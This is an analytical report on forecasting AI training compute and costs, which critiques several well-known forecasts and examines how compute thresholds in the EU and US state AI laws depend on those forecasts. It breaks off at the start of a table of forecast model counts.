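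Later models fit the pattern. In o3's training chart, increasing reinforcement learning compute by four orders of magnitude raised the score from about 26% to 88%. With ten times the reinforcement learning compute of o1, o3 also matched o1's scores using about a third of the tokens, so the extra training had roughly the same effect as tripling inference compute.

Ord then compares this with pre-training. Older studies suggest that increasing training compute a hundredfold, the usual rule for one GPT number, improves performance about as much as increasing inference compute 1,000-fold. Because reinforcement learning has half the slope of inference, it would need 1,000,000 times the compute for the same gain. Ord links this inefficiency to how little a model learns from each attempt. In pre-training the model can learn from every token, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of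 tokens and find out only whether the final answer was right. He estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pre-training.

Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, scaling it up another tenfold multiplies total training compute by 5.5. A company could get the same performance gain by letting the model generate three times as much text at inference. For Grok 4 to improve by a full GPT generation through more reinforcement learning, xAI would have to replace each GPU in its data centre with five data centres of the same size.

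Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that longer reasoning is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already sometimes do. But it questions the factor of 10,000 because that figure rests on slopes read from a few points on company charts. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient when it was a small expense. In one comparison, the slope for an improved algorithm was more than twice that for a standard one.

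That objection is strong because Ord's ratios are powers of ten, and doubling the slope halves the exponent. The 10,000 becomes 100 and the 1,000,000 becomes 1,000. However, the improved algorithm was tested at much smaller scales than o1 and o3, so its slope may not apply to them. Returns also flatten eventually. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, fitted S-shaped curves to performance.

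Part of the disagreement is about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at things it could already do. If it only improves reliability, companies should put more of their money into pre-training. Shen and colleagues found some evidence of both. On easy chess puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes brought a correct move with a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves. The success rate on a single attempt kept rising, but for the larger models the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts hardly changed. More pre-training often improved that chance more than further reinforcement learning did.

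Epoch AI also replies that the cost of a given ability keeps falling. To solve about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths questions, o4-mini needed around 43 million output tokens in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. Its tokens are more expensive, so the total cost fell only roughly threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI accepts, however, that the newest abilities can be expensive when they first appear.

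### Exchanging training for inference

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) studied how far developers could substitute training compute for inference compute, and vice versa. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* repeats their rule of thumb that each technique can save about one order of magnitude of one kind of compute by using one to two orders of magnitude more of the other. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, an essay by Ord, gives an equivalent range, in which 10 times the inference compute is worth 3 to 10 times the pre-training compute. Ord cites Villalobos and Atkinson, so his range isn't independent support.

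The simplest technique is to try again. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 70 attempts raise the chance of at least one success to 97%, but if the chance is zero, extra attempts don't help. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found a similar limit in practice. On problems where a small model already had some success, extra inference-time compute let it beat a model 14 times its size for the same total FLOP. The best way to use that compute depended on the difficulty of the question, and adjusting the method to the difficulty was more than four times as compute-efficient as picking the best of many attempts.

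*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) grouped released models by training compute and compared how many tokens each group needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. The group with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens, compared with 111,300 for the other group. The paper gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25-fold, but the token counts differ only 14-fold. Both factors are within Villalobos and Atkinson's range. They overstate the increase in inference FLOP, since a model with less training compute is usually smaller and uses less computation per token.

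The amount of inference compute needed to replace a given amount of training compute varies a lot between tasks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much compute to train as gpt-oss-20b. On SciCode, a scientific programming test, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token. On tau2-bench, which tests the use of software tools, the smaller one gained more. Scores also levelled off beyond some number of tokens in every release period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, so extra tokens can make up for weaker training only up to a point.

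Whether the exchange pays depends on how much people will use the model. Suppose training costs T, serving the model over its lifetime costs I, and a tenfold cut in training makes serving x times as expensive. The company saves 0.9T and pays an extra (x − 1) × I, so it comes out ahead only if

I < 0.9T ÷ (x − 1)

For a $100 million run and x = 25, training a tenth as much would save money overall only if lifetime serving costs were below $4 million. At x = 14, the limit is $7 million. Training ten times as much adds 9T to the training cost T and divides the lifetime serving cost I by x, which saves money overall once I is more than about 9.5 times T.

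Epoch AI reports that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, about four times the roughly $450 million midpoint estimate for the final training runs of its released models. On these numbers, neither a tenfold cut in training nor a tenfold increase would have saved money overall, although smaller changes might have. The $1.8 billion probably excludes what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products, so the case for more training was somewhat stronger than these numbers suggest.

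Hardware is also changing the balance between training and inference. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If the cost of running a model falls faster than the cost of training one, companies have more reason to substitute inference for training.

Expected use affects a model's size as well as its budget. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, fixed a training budget and an inference budget, then looked for the best model within them. An inference budget of 140 billion operations per token allows one attempt from a model with 70 billion parameters, or 70 attempts from a model with one billion. Based on 106 small models, they concluded that developers who plan on repeated attempts should train much smaller models on far more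 data than the usual 20 tokens per parameter. They counted a question as solved if any attempt was right, which is useful only when someone can identify the right attempt.

A small model can therefore cost as much to train as a large one. Training a model with 25 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens takes 1.2×10^24 FLOP, the same as training one with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. Ruiloba Portilla finds that model sizes have halved about every 15 months relative to what the older rule recommends.

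### What to count as training compute

Even a developer with complete records would have to decide where a training run begins. For example, a large model can generate training data for a smaller one, and it's debatable whether the smaller model's training compute should include the larger model's.

The total depends heavily on which computation is counted. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that around 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, which means training another model on its answers. Generating those tokens with R1 takes about 3×10^20 FLOP, and training a 32-billion-parameter student on them takes about 8×10^20. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 itself took 4×10^24 FLOP, nearly 4,000 times as much as the two steps together. Those two steps exclude the student's own pre-training as one of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models.

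Distillation doesn't transfer everything, which makes "the same performance for less" hard to define:

| Model | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled into Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled into Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled into Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student nearly matches its teacher on MATH, a set of competition problems, but scores almost a third lower on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI believes, with low confidence, that distillation can reduce the compute needed across a broad range of abilities severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

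Whether to include the cost of training the teacher depends on what the forecast is for. A company catching up pays only for the teacher's answers, but a company with no stronger model to learn from would have to train the teacher as well. A forecaster who adds up the whole industry's training compute should count each teacher once, however many students it has.

Several releases can also share a base model. In its estimate of OpenAI's 2024 spending, Epoch AI assumed that the reasoning models from o1-preview to the first version of o3 took 1% to 30% of the compute of their base models, which were presumably GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. If a base model took 3.8×10^25 FLOP and three reasoning models built on it each took another 10%, the four models' total training compute would add up to 1.6×10^26 FLOP. That sum counts the base model's compute four times, and the chips would have performed only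 4.9×10^25 FLOP. The compute multiplier from the base model to a reasoning model would be 1.1, even if the reasoning model were much better.

The base model may even belong to another company. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pre-training and then large-scale reinforcement learning on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot. Cursor started Composer 2.5 from the same checkpoint. It is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. If Cursor had used as much compute on Composer 2.5 as Moonshot used for pre-training, and the tenfold figure is measured against the two combined, the new model would need 20 times the compute that Cursor itself used for Composer 2.5.

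## How errors in a multiplier grow in forecasts

A slightly wrong multiplier adds little error to a forecast of the next model's cost. But people forecasting AI risk often look five or ten years ahead, so they apply the same wrong multiplier many times and the error compounds.

If S is the starting value and m the multiplier, the forecast after n steps is S × m^n. Taking logarithms gives

log error of the forecast = log error of S + n × log error of m

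A step can be a year or a generation. The table shows how far apart two forecasts end up when only their growth assumptions differ.

| Assumptions compared | Period | Lower growth | Higher growth | Ratio | Difference in log10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.4 or 3.5 times a year | 4 years | 33 | 150 | 4.5 | 0.66 |
| 2.0 or 2.9 times a year | 4 years | 16 | 71 | 4.4 | 0.65 |
| 100 times per generation, lasting three years or two | 6 years | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 2.0 |

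Grok 4's estimated amortised training cost in mid-2025 was $500 million. From there, the cost of the largest run would reach $17 billion by mid-2029 if it grew 2.4 times a year, or $75 billion if it grew 3.5 times a year, Epoch AI's current figure. Much of the uncertainty remains even at the lower rate, because the 90% interval that Cottier and colleagues give for it, 2.0 to 2.9, implies costs from $8 billion to $35 billion.

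The two forecasts in the last row use the same multiplier and differ only in the number of generations in six years. With a hundredfold multiplier, each extra generation adds 2 to the log error.

An error in the starting value doesn't grow over the forecast if the multiplier comes from a separate source. The rival estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute differ by a factor of four, and a forecast based on the wrong one stays off by a factor of four however many steps ahead it goes. The error does grow if the forecaster also calculates the multiplier from the step between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. An estimate that is four times too high then makes the multiplier four times too high as well, and a forecast two such steps ahead is 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, times too high.

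The formula assumes that the multiplier is wrong by the same factor at every step. If growth instead varies randomly around the expected rate, the errors partly cancel and the typical log error grows with the square root of n. A constant yearly error of a factor of 1.5 compounds to a factor of 5.1 after four years, while independent errors of that size typically compound to a factor of about 2.3.

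### When errors in the components cancel

Cost is roughly compute divided by price-performance, so

log error of cost = log error of compute − log error of price-performance

Suppose a forecaster expects a new chip to double price-performance, but the chip is late. A developer with a fixed budget then buys half the expected compute. The forecasts for price-performance and compute are both twice the actual values, but the cost forecast is correct. If the developer has a fixed compute target instead, it buys more of the old chips, and the run costs twice the forecast.

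The errors compound when demand for chips is stronger than expected. Companies buy more compute than the forecaster assumed, and the resulting shortage raises prices. If compute is twice as high as forecast and price-performance is half as high, the actual cost is four times the forecast.

For a forecast of capabilities it works the other way round, because effective compute multiplies training compute by algorithmic efficiency. A late chip means less training compute and probably fewer experiments, which slows efficiency gains too. If two log errors each have a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ, then

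standard deviation for a quotient = σ × √(2(1 − ρ))

standard deviation for a product = σ × √(2(1 + ρ))

If two estimates are each typically off by a factor of two (σ = 0.3 in log10 units) and their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.8, their quotient is typically off by a factor of 1.5 and their product by a factor of 3.7.

Run length, one component of the multiplier, may soon stop growing. Epoch AI finds that training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and sees economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months. On current trends, runs will reach that limit around 2027, with an interval from 2025 to 2029. If nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5 times a year to 3.6, and a three-year forecast at the old rate would be 2.7 times too high. Using more chips instead would keep the compute forecast accurate, but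 the yearly multiplier for capital cost would be 1.4 times as large as before.

### A small backtest on the GPT series

A multiplier can fit past models well and still forecast badly, because whoever chose it had already seen those models. In a fair backtest, the tester forecasts costs one and two generations ahead from each release date, using only the data available then, and compares the log errors with those of an annual trend and a no-growth forecast. The tester should also decide beforehand which models count, because dropping the disappointing ones later is tempting.

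The table applies this to the training compute of the GPT series, using the estimates given earlier. A positive log error means the forecast was too high. The fitted multiplier is the geometric mean of all earlier steps between whole-numbered GPT models. For forecasts made at GPT-2 and GPT-3, the published trend is OpenAI's figure of 11.5-fold growth a year. For forecasts made at GPT-4, it is the fourfold growth a year found by Sevilla and colleagues.

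| Forecast | Fitted multiplier | Fixed 100 times | Published annual trend | Annual trend fitted to GPT models only | No growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | −1.4 | −0.5 | −1.1 | −0.4 | −2.5 |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 0.0 | +0.2 | +1.1 | +3.3 | −1.8 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | Over +0.7 | Over +0.9 | Over +0.3 | Over +1.6 | Above −1.1 |
| GPT-2 to GPT-4 | −2.1 | −0.3 | 0.0 | +2.2 | −4.3 |
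| GPT-3 to GPT-5 | Over +0.6 | Over +1.0 | Over +2.5 | Over +6.5 | Above −3.0 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-6 | +2.0 | +2.4 | +0.5 | +2.4 | −1.6 |

The fixed hundredfold rule does well up to GPT-4, but this hardly counts as forecasting because the rule partly summarizes the steps between those generations. Over the two generations after GPT-4, assuming no growth would have given a closer forecast than either multiplier.

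The published trend was 14 times too low for the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and 14 times too high for the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so it matches the total growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4 only because the two errors happen to cancel. The calculation also uses the actual release dates, which gives the trend an unfair advantage. At fourfold annual growth, guessing a release date wrong by a year adds 0.6 to the log error.

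Annual rates aren't always better than per-generation ones. In most rows, an annual rate fitted to the GPT models alone would have done worse than the fitted multiplier, because the first models came out only months apart. The published trends did better after GPT-4, probably because they drew on many developers' models.

The six rows are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they cover only four steps, one of which has only an upper bound, and the two-generation forecasts reuse the same steps. If two methods were equally good, one of them would still win all four steps by chance one time in eight. A method would need six straight wins to get below the usual 5% significance level. The test therefore can't rank the methods reliably, but it does show that a multiplier that fitted GPT-4 almost perfectly gave a forecast a hundred times too high two generations later.

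### From growth rates to dates

Forecasts of risk often ask when training compute will reach some level:

years needed = ln(target ÷ current level) ÷ ln(annual growth factor)

An error in the growth rate multiplies the whole waiting time, while an error in the current level shifts the date by a fixed amount. If the current level is a quarter of the estimate, compute reaches the target ten months later than forecast when it grows fivefold a year, and 19 months later when it grows 2.4-fold.

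Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that training compute growing fourfold a year would reach about 3×10^29 FLOP by the end of the decade, and that a national project could bring this forward to the end of 2027. Pooling existing computing resources under one organisation would alone gain about a year. At fourfold growth, that is the same as quadrupling the starting value.

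### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, estimates how much compute would be enough to train "transformative AI". It bases the estimate on biological comparisons, such as the computation a human brain performs. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, Cotra defines transformative AI as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster. According to Epoch AI's summary, the framework treats compute as the key bottleneck. The forecast date therefore depends on when somebody can afford enough compute, and the forecast is built from three growth rates.

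| Input | Cotra's assumption | Record so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending on the largest run | $1 billion in 2025, then 1.4 times a year | $500 million in 2025 (Grok 4), after growth of 2.4–3.5 times a year |
| Computing power per dollar | 1.3 times a year | 1.4–1.5 times a year |
| Algorithmic efficiency | About 1.3 times a year | About 3 times a year |

Cotra's spending figure for 2025 was twice the actual level, but the forecast then assumed slower growth than the trend, which would tend to offset the first error. If costs had kept growing by a factor of 2.4 a year from Grok 4's level, they would have caught up with Cotra's path after about 16 months, near the end of 2026. But Astra's estimated amortised cost, $480–880 million, is still below the roughly $1.5 billion on that path.

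The efficiency assumption is much further off. The difference between growth of 1.3 and 3 times a year compounds to a factor of about 140 between 2020 and 2026. John Crox's 2025 report card, cited in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, also found that Cotra had underestimated the growth of effective compute. Tom Davidson had reached the same conclusion, and his model, which came after Cotra's, moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

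Cotra's growth rates from 2025 onwards together multiply effective compute by about 2.5 a year, or 11 orders of magnitude over the 28 years to 2053. If only the efficiency rate changes, to 3 times a year, effective compute grows 5.6 times a year and reaches the same total in less than 15 years, which moves the date from 2053 to about 2040. The date would move less in the full model, which limits both spending and efficiency gains and spreads its probability over many possible compute requirements.

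### Aschenbrenner's clusters

Former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) argued that artificial general intelligence by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He assumed that training compute and algorithmic efficiency would each grow 3.2-fold a year (half an order of magnitude), and that turning chatbots into agents would bring further gains.

Situational Awareness' *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of the same work, applies the compute rate to the largest training clusters:

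| Year | H100 equivalents | Capital cost | Power | Largest known site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions | 100 MW | Colossus 1: 100,000 GPUs, 150 MW |
| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 GW | Colossus 2: 1.5 million, about $34 billion, 946 MW of IT power |
| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 GW | Hyperion (expected): 3.7 million, about $84 billion, 1.6 GW of IT power |
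| 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 GW | – |

The table's estimates for 2024 and 2026 have been very accurate for a rough calculation. The 2028 estimate looks too high, judging by the sites under construction.

Training runs have used less computing power than the largest sites offer. OpenAI trained Astra on the equivalent of about 250,000 H100s, a quarter of the 2026 figure. If training compute had grown 3.2 times a year from August 2022, Aschenbrenner's date for GPT-4, it would have reached 2.3×10^27 FLOP by Astra's release, about three times the hardware estimate.

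The 2030 cost and power figures in Aschenbrenner's table don't quite follow from their assumptions. He starts from $500 million for GPT-4's cluster and says that a 35% annual improvement in FLOP per dollar gives $1 trillion. That rate gives about $450 billion if applied over the full eight years, or about $830 billion if applied only from 2024. For power, the table assumes 1 kilowatt per H100 equivalent throughout, although the chapter cites an estimate of 1.4 kilowatts for 2024. If efficiency improved from that level by 26–40% a year until 2030, 100 million H100 equivalents would need 19–35 GW rather than 100 GW.

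*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extrapolated measured trends instead and projected that a leading supercomputer in June 2030 would cost $200 billion in hardware and draw 9 GW of power. Most of the gap in cost comes from a modest difference in growth. To go from $500 million to $1 trillion in eight years, costs must grow 2.6 times a year, while the cost of leading supercomputers has roughly doubled annually. Over eight years, that difference alone compounds to a factor of eight.

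Aschenbrenner's date for AGI is less sensitive to the multiplier because it was only a few years away. If AGI requires five orders of magnitude more effective compute than was available in August 2022, growth of one order a year would reach that level in August 2027. If efficiency triples each year and compute grows as fast as Epoch AI's frontier trend, the date moves to late 2026. At OpenAI's own pace between GPT-4 and Astra, it moves to mid-2028. Whether that much effective compute is enough for AGI is a much harder question.

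*How did Leo do?*, an evaluation from early 2026, identified revenue as Aschenbrenner's clearest miss. He had sketched one large company reaching an annual rate of $100 billion in AI revenue by mid-2026, and the most generous count at the time of the evaluation was $60 billion. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* gives much lower figures for spring 2026, at $25 billion or more for OpenAI and $19–20 billion for Anthropic. But Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion. Another quarter of 47% growth would bring that rate to $100 billion, about half a year later than Aschenbrenner sketched.

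### The AI 2027 compute forecast

AI 2027 is a scenario of rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project released in April 2025. Its hardware assumptions come from Dean (2025), *Compute Forecast*. Under these assumptions, the world's AI computing power grows 2.25 times a year and the leading company's share of it grows about 1.5 times, so that company's compute grows 3.4 times a year. Computing power per dollar improves about 1.4 times a year, so the company's spending on compute grows 2.4 times a year.

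| Quantity | Forecast | Estimate so far | Forecast ÷ estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World AI chips, end of 2025 | 18 million H100 equivalents | About 20 million | 0.9 |
| Leading company's average capacity in 2025 | 1 million H100 equivalents | About 0.9 million (OpenAI) | 1.1 |
| Leading company's compute spending in 2026 | $30–40 billion | About $50 billion (OpenAI's commitment) | 0.6–0.8 |
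| Largest run by May 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 4.6×10^26 (Grok-3) | 2.2 |
| Largest run by February 2026 | 4×10^27 FLOP | About 5×10^26 (Grok-3 or Grok 4) | About 8 |

Dean's forecasts were close for chips and capacity and somewhat low for spending, but the forecast for single runs was soon about eight times too high. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 was the first model to exceed even 10^26 FLOP.

The weak component was the share of a company's chips used for one run and the length of that run. Dean expected the leading company to devote 40% of its compute to the February 2026 model, or about 650,000 H100 equivalents for eight months. Astra used about 250,000, and the estimate of its compute assumes three months. Part of the gap arises because the 40% covers all the company's training, including post-training, whereas the estimates in the table are for individual models.

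Dean's next run reaches 2×10^28 FLOP by March 2027, about 25 times the estimate for Astra. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) quotes Huang as writing that OpenAI has "400K GPUs coming online next". At 40% utilisation in 16-bit format, 400,000 Blackwell GPUs would take about 19 months to complete such a run, so OpenAI is very unlikely to finish one by March.

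AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* concluded that progress was running at 58–66% of the forecast pace. In the AI 2027 scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. The scenario allowed 21 months from April 2025 until the start of that period and 32 until its end. At 65% of the pace, these become 32 and 49 months, which would shift the period to between late 2027 and mid-2029.

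The forecast also depends on the choice of average. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives a median pace of 84%, which would bring the end of the period forward by 11 months, to June 2028, but the authors consider this a worse indicator. They also expect growth in training compute and the number of researchers to slow, which would push the dates back. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes their later model, in which the growth rate of effective compute changes with compute trends, human labour and AI's own contribution to research.

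### Deutsche Bank's $900 billion

In October 2026, Deutsche Bank's research institute estimated what it would take to train an AGI-level model, assuming it needs 10^30 FLOP. According to Sina's *德银：2030年或迎来超级智能时代 但AI投资回报并不依赖AGI实现* (2026), a Chinese news report on the bank's note, a four-month run would need about 7.8 million of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell. The chips would draw 26 GW, and the hardware would cost about $900 billion.

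The bank expects the computing and power hardware for such a training run to have a capital cost of perhaps $200 billion by 2030 if current trends continue, and a single run to cost about $20 billion. The two figures are consistent, because by Cottier and colleagues' formula, $200 billion of hardware loses about 11% of its value, or $21 billion, in four months. Under the same formula, the amortised cost of the run on today's hardware would be about $96 billion.

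The fall from $900 billion to $200 billion requires price-performance to improve about 46% a year for four years, close to the recent trend. At Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's older rate of 33% a year, the hardware would cost about $290 billion.

The chip count also depends on the number format. Each chip would have to perform about 1.2×10^16 operations per second throughout the run. That is twice the 16-bit peak Dean projected for Rubin, so the bank must be assuming less precise arithmetic. At Dean's peak speed and 40% utilisation, the run would need about 40 million chips.

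The bank's estimate doesn't settle when anyone would train such a model. Starting from Astra's estimated 8×10^26 FLOP in September 2026, the growth rate moves the date by almost four years:

| Growth in training compute | 3×10^29 FLOP | 10^30 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times a year (hundredfold every two years) | Spring 2029 | October 2029 |
| 5 times a year (Epoch AI's trend) | Spring 2030 | Early 2031 |
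| 4 times a year | End of 2030 | October 2031 |
| 2.8 times a year (OpenAI from GPT-4 to Astra) | Spring 2032 | Mid-2033 |

The requirement of 10^30 FLOP is itself a guess. If the true figure is ten times higher, the date will be another 17 months later at growth of 5 times a year, or 27 months later at 2.8 times.

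## Effects on compute thresholds and safety planning

Several laws on frontier AI apply only to models above a compute threshold. Legislators set the threshold once, but the size of the largest runs, the price of a run and the compute needed for a given capability all keep changing. A regulator who relies on a wrong multiplier can therefore misjudge when models will start to cross the threshold and how many will do so.

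### Laws that depend on compute or cost

The EU's threshold is the lowest. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*). According to the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the developer must then evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since August 2, 2026 the Commission has been able to restrict access to models and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

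The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if that compute cost over $100 million at average cloud prices. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and convened a working group on frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) kept the compute threshold but replaced the cost test with one based on the developer's revenue.

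The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, had a $100 million cost test for the final training run. *Senate Bill S8828* (2026) repealed that text and adopted California's definitions.

| Law | Compute test | Money test | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP | None | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | Over 10^26 operations | Over $100 million at cloud prices | Vetoed in 2024 |
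| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in yearly revenue, for the heavier duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 text | Over 10^26 operations | Over $100 million at cloud prices | Replaced in March 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in yearly revenue, for the heavier duties | Enforceable from January 2027 |

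The cost test would have become stricter or looser as chip prices changed. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, or $140 million at $2 an hour, so it would have met both tests. On B200s, the same run would have cost $71 million at the spot price of early March 2026 and $151 million six weeks later. The developer would have been exempt at the first price but not the second. The bills referred to average cloud prices, which move less than spot prices, but a developer could still have gained or lost an exemption by waiting.

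In the long run, cheaper chips would have raised the threshold. At the March 2026 price, $100 million buys about 1.4×10^26 FLOP. If price-performance keeps improving by a factor of 1.49 a year, the same sum will buy 10^27 FLOP five years later.

A model trained with more than 10^26 operations counts as a frontier model regardless of its developer's revenue, and its developer must publish a transparency report and disclose critical safety incidents. Only a developer whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of the model. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, this revenue test replaced a definition of large developers as companies that had spent over $100 million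 in total on compute for training frontier models.

Revenue is easier to check than compute spending, but a revenue threshold can miss a new company that has raised billions from investors and sold very little.

### What counts towards a threshold

The EU and both states count post-training compute toward their thresholds, so the totals include the rapidly growing amount used for reinforcement learning. A model that took 6×10^25 FLOP to pre-train would cross the 10^26 threshold if its developer used the same amount again for reinforcement learning. Under the EU guidelines, later work by the same developer counts as part of the same model, and developers should keep monitoring the total after release.

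They are also the most detailed about what belongs in the sum:

| Use of compute | Counted by the EU? |
| --- | --- |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
| Training older models whose weights go into the new one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data | No |
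| Evaluations and red-teaming (attempts to provoke harmful behaviour) | No |
| Training the teacher model in distillation | No |
| Training separate reward models for reinforcement learning | No |

A company that distils a large model into a small one therefore counts the compute used to generate the teacher's answers, if those answers are private, but not the compute used to train the teacher. For a distillation like DeepSeek-R1's, this adds about 10^21 FLOP to the student's pre-training compute and leaves out the 4×10^24 FLOP used to train R1.

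New York's 2025 text had a separate rule covering models distilled from a frontier model if their own compute cost more than $5 million. But a distillation step of 10^21 FLOP costs around $1,500 in H100 rent, so a developer that already had a suitable base model could have made a capable student model for far less than $5 million. The amended law has no such rule.

Under EU rules, a company that modifies another company's model becomes responsible as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to the law firm Freshfields. If the company doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, it must use a third of 10^25 FLOP as the limit for a model with systemic risk. For an original trained with 10^26 FLOP, the limit is 3.3×10^25 FLOP if the modifier knows or can estimate the total, and 3.3×10^24 FLOP otherwise. SB 1047 had a fixed limit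 of 3×10^25 operations and $10 million for fine-tuning.

SB 53 counts the compute from the original training run and any later reinforcement learning the developer applies, but it doesn't specify whether a company that builds on someone else's open model must include the compute the original developer used. This could determine whether the law covers a company like Cursor, which post-trains a model from Moonshot.

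Developers rarely need a multiplier to tell whether their own models will cross a compute threshold. The EU expects them to estimate a model's total training compute before the main run starts, and accepts an error of 30%. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that error equals about two months of growth. Forecasts matter much more to regulators, who have to hire staff and write tests years before they receive any notification.

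### When the largest run crosses a line

From 2×10^25 FLOP, roughly the estimate for GPT-4, the waiting times depend heavily on the growth rate:

| Annual growth in training compute | Years to 10^26 | Date | Years to 10^27 | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times (hundredfold every two years) | 0.7 | November 2023 | 1.7 | November 2024 |
| 5 times (Epoch AI's trend for frontier language models) | 1.0 | March 2024 | 2.4 | August 2025 |
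| 2.5 times (the current growth of AI chip sales) | 1.8 | December 2024 | 4.3 | June 2027 |

The first model above 10^26 FLOP was probably Grok-3, in February 2025. That was 11 months later than growth of 5 times a year implied, even though Grok-3's training compute was almost exactly on the trend line. The gap arose because the largest run grows in jumps, and xAI went from below the threshold to 4.6 times the threshold in a single step. A regulator who knew the exact growth rate could still have predicted the crossing nearly a year too early.

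No model has clearly passed 10^27 FLOP. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is 8×10^26, with an upper limit of 3×10^27. Unless a company passed the threshold without disclosing it, the forecast based on fivefold annual growth was more than a year too early.

Suppose that in March 2023 an agency had planned to have evaluators ready for the first 10^27 FLOP model, and that hiring and training them took two years. If it assumed training compute would grow 2.5 times a year, it would have expected the model in mid-2027 and started hiring in mid-2025. If compute had instead grown 5 times a year, the model would have arrived two months after hiring began, 22 months before the evaluators were ready. Until then, the agency would have had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks.

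An agency that expected tenfold annual growth would have started hiring at once and been ready in March 2025. If growth was 2.5-fold a year, the agency would then have paid its evaluators for about two years and three months before the model arrived. It would also have designed its tests with little idea of what such a model could do, and might have had to redo them.

Being late seems worse than being early if a model can cause serious harm, because an early team can at least practise on smaller models. But a small agency may not be able to keep specialists for years without the work it hired them for.

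The EU had a milder version of this problem. In July 2025, the Commission noted in its guidelines that the supply of outside evaluators was still developing and that their methods might be inconsistent. The duties began to apply two weeks later, though the Commission could not impose fines for another year.

### How many models a threshold covers

A regulator also needs to know how many models to expect. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models will exceed each threshold by the end of each year. The table gives its median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

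| Threshold (FLOP) | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
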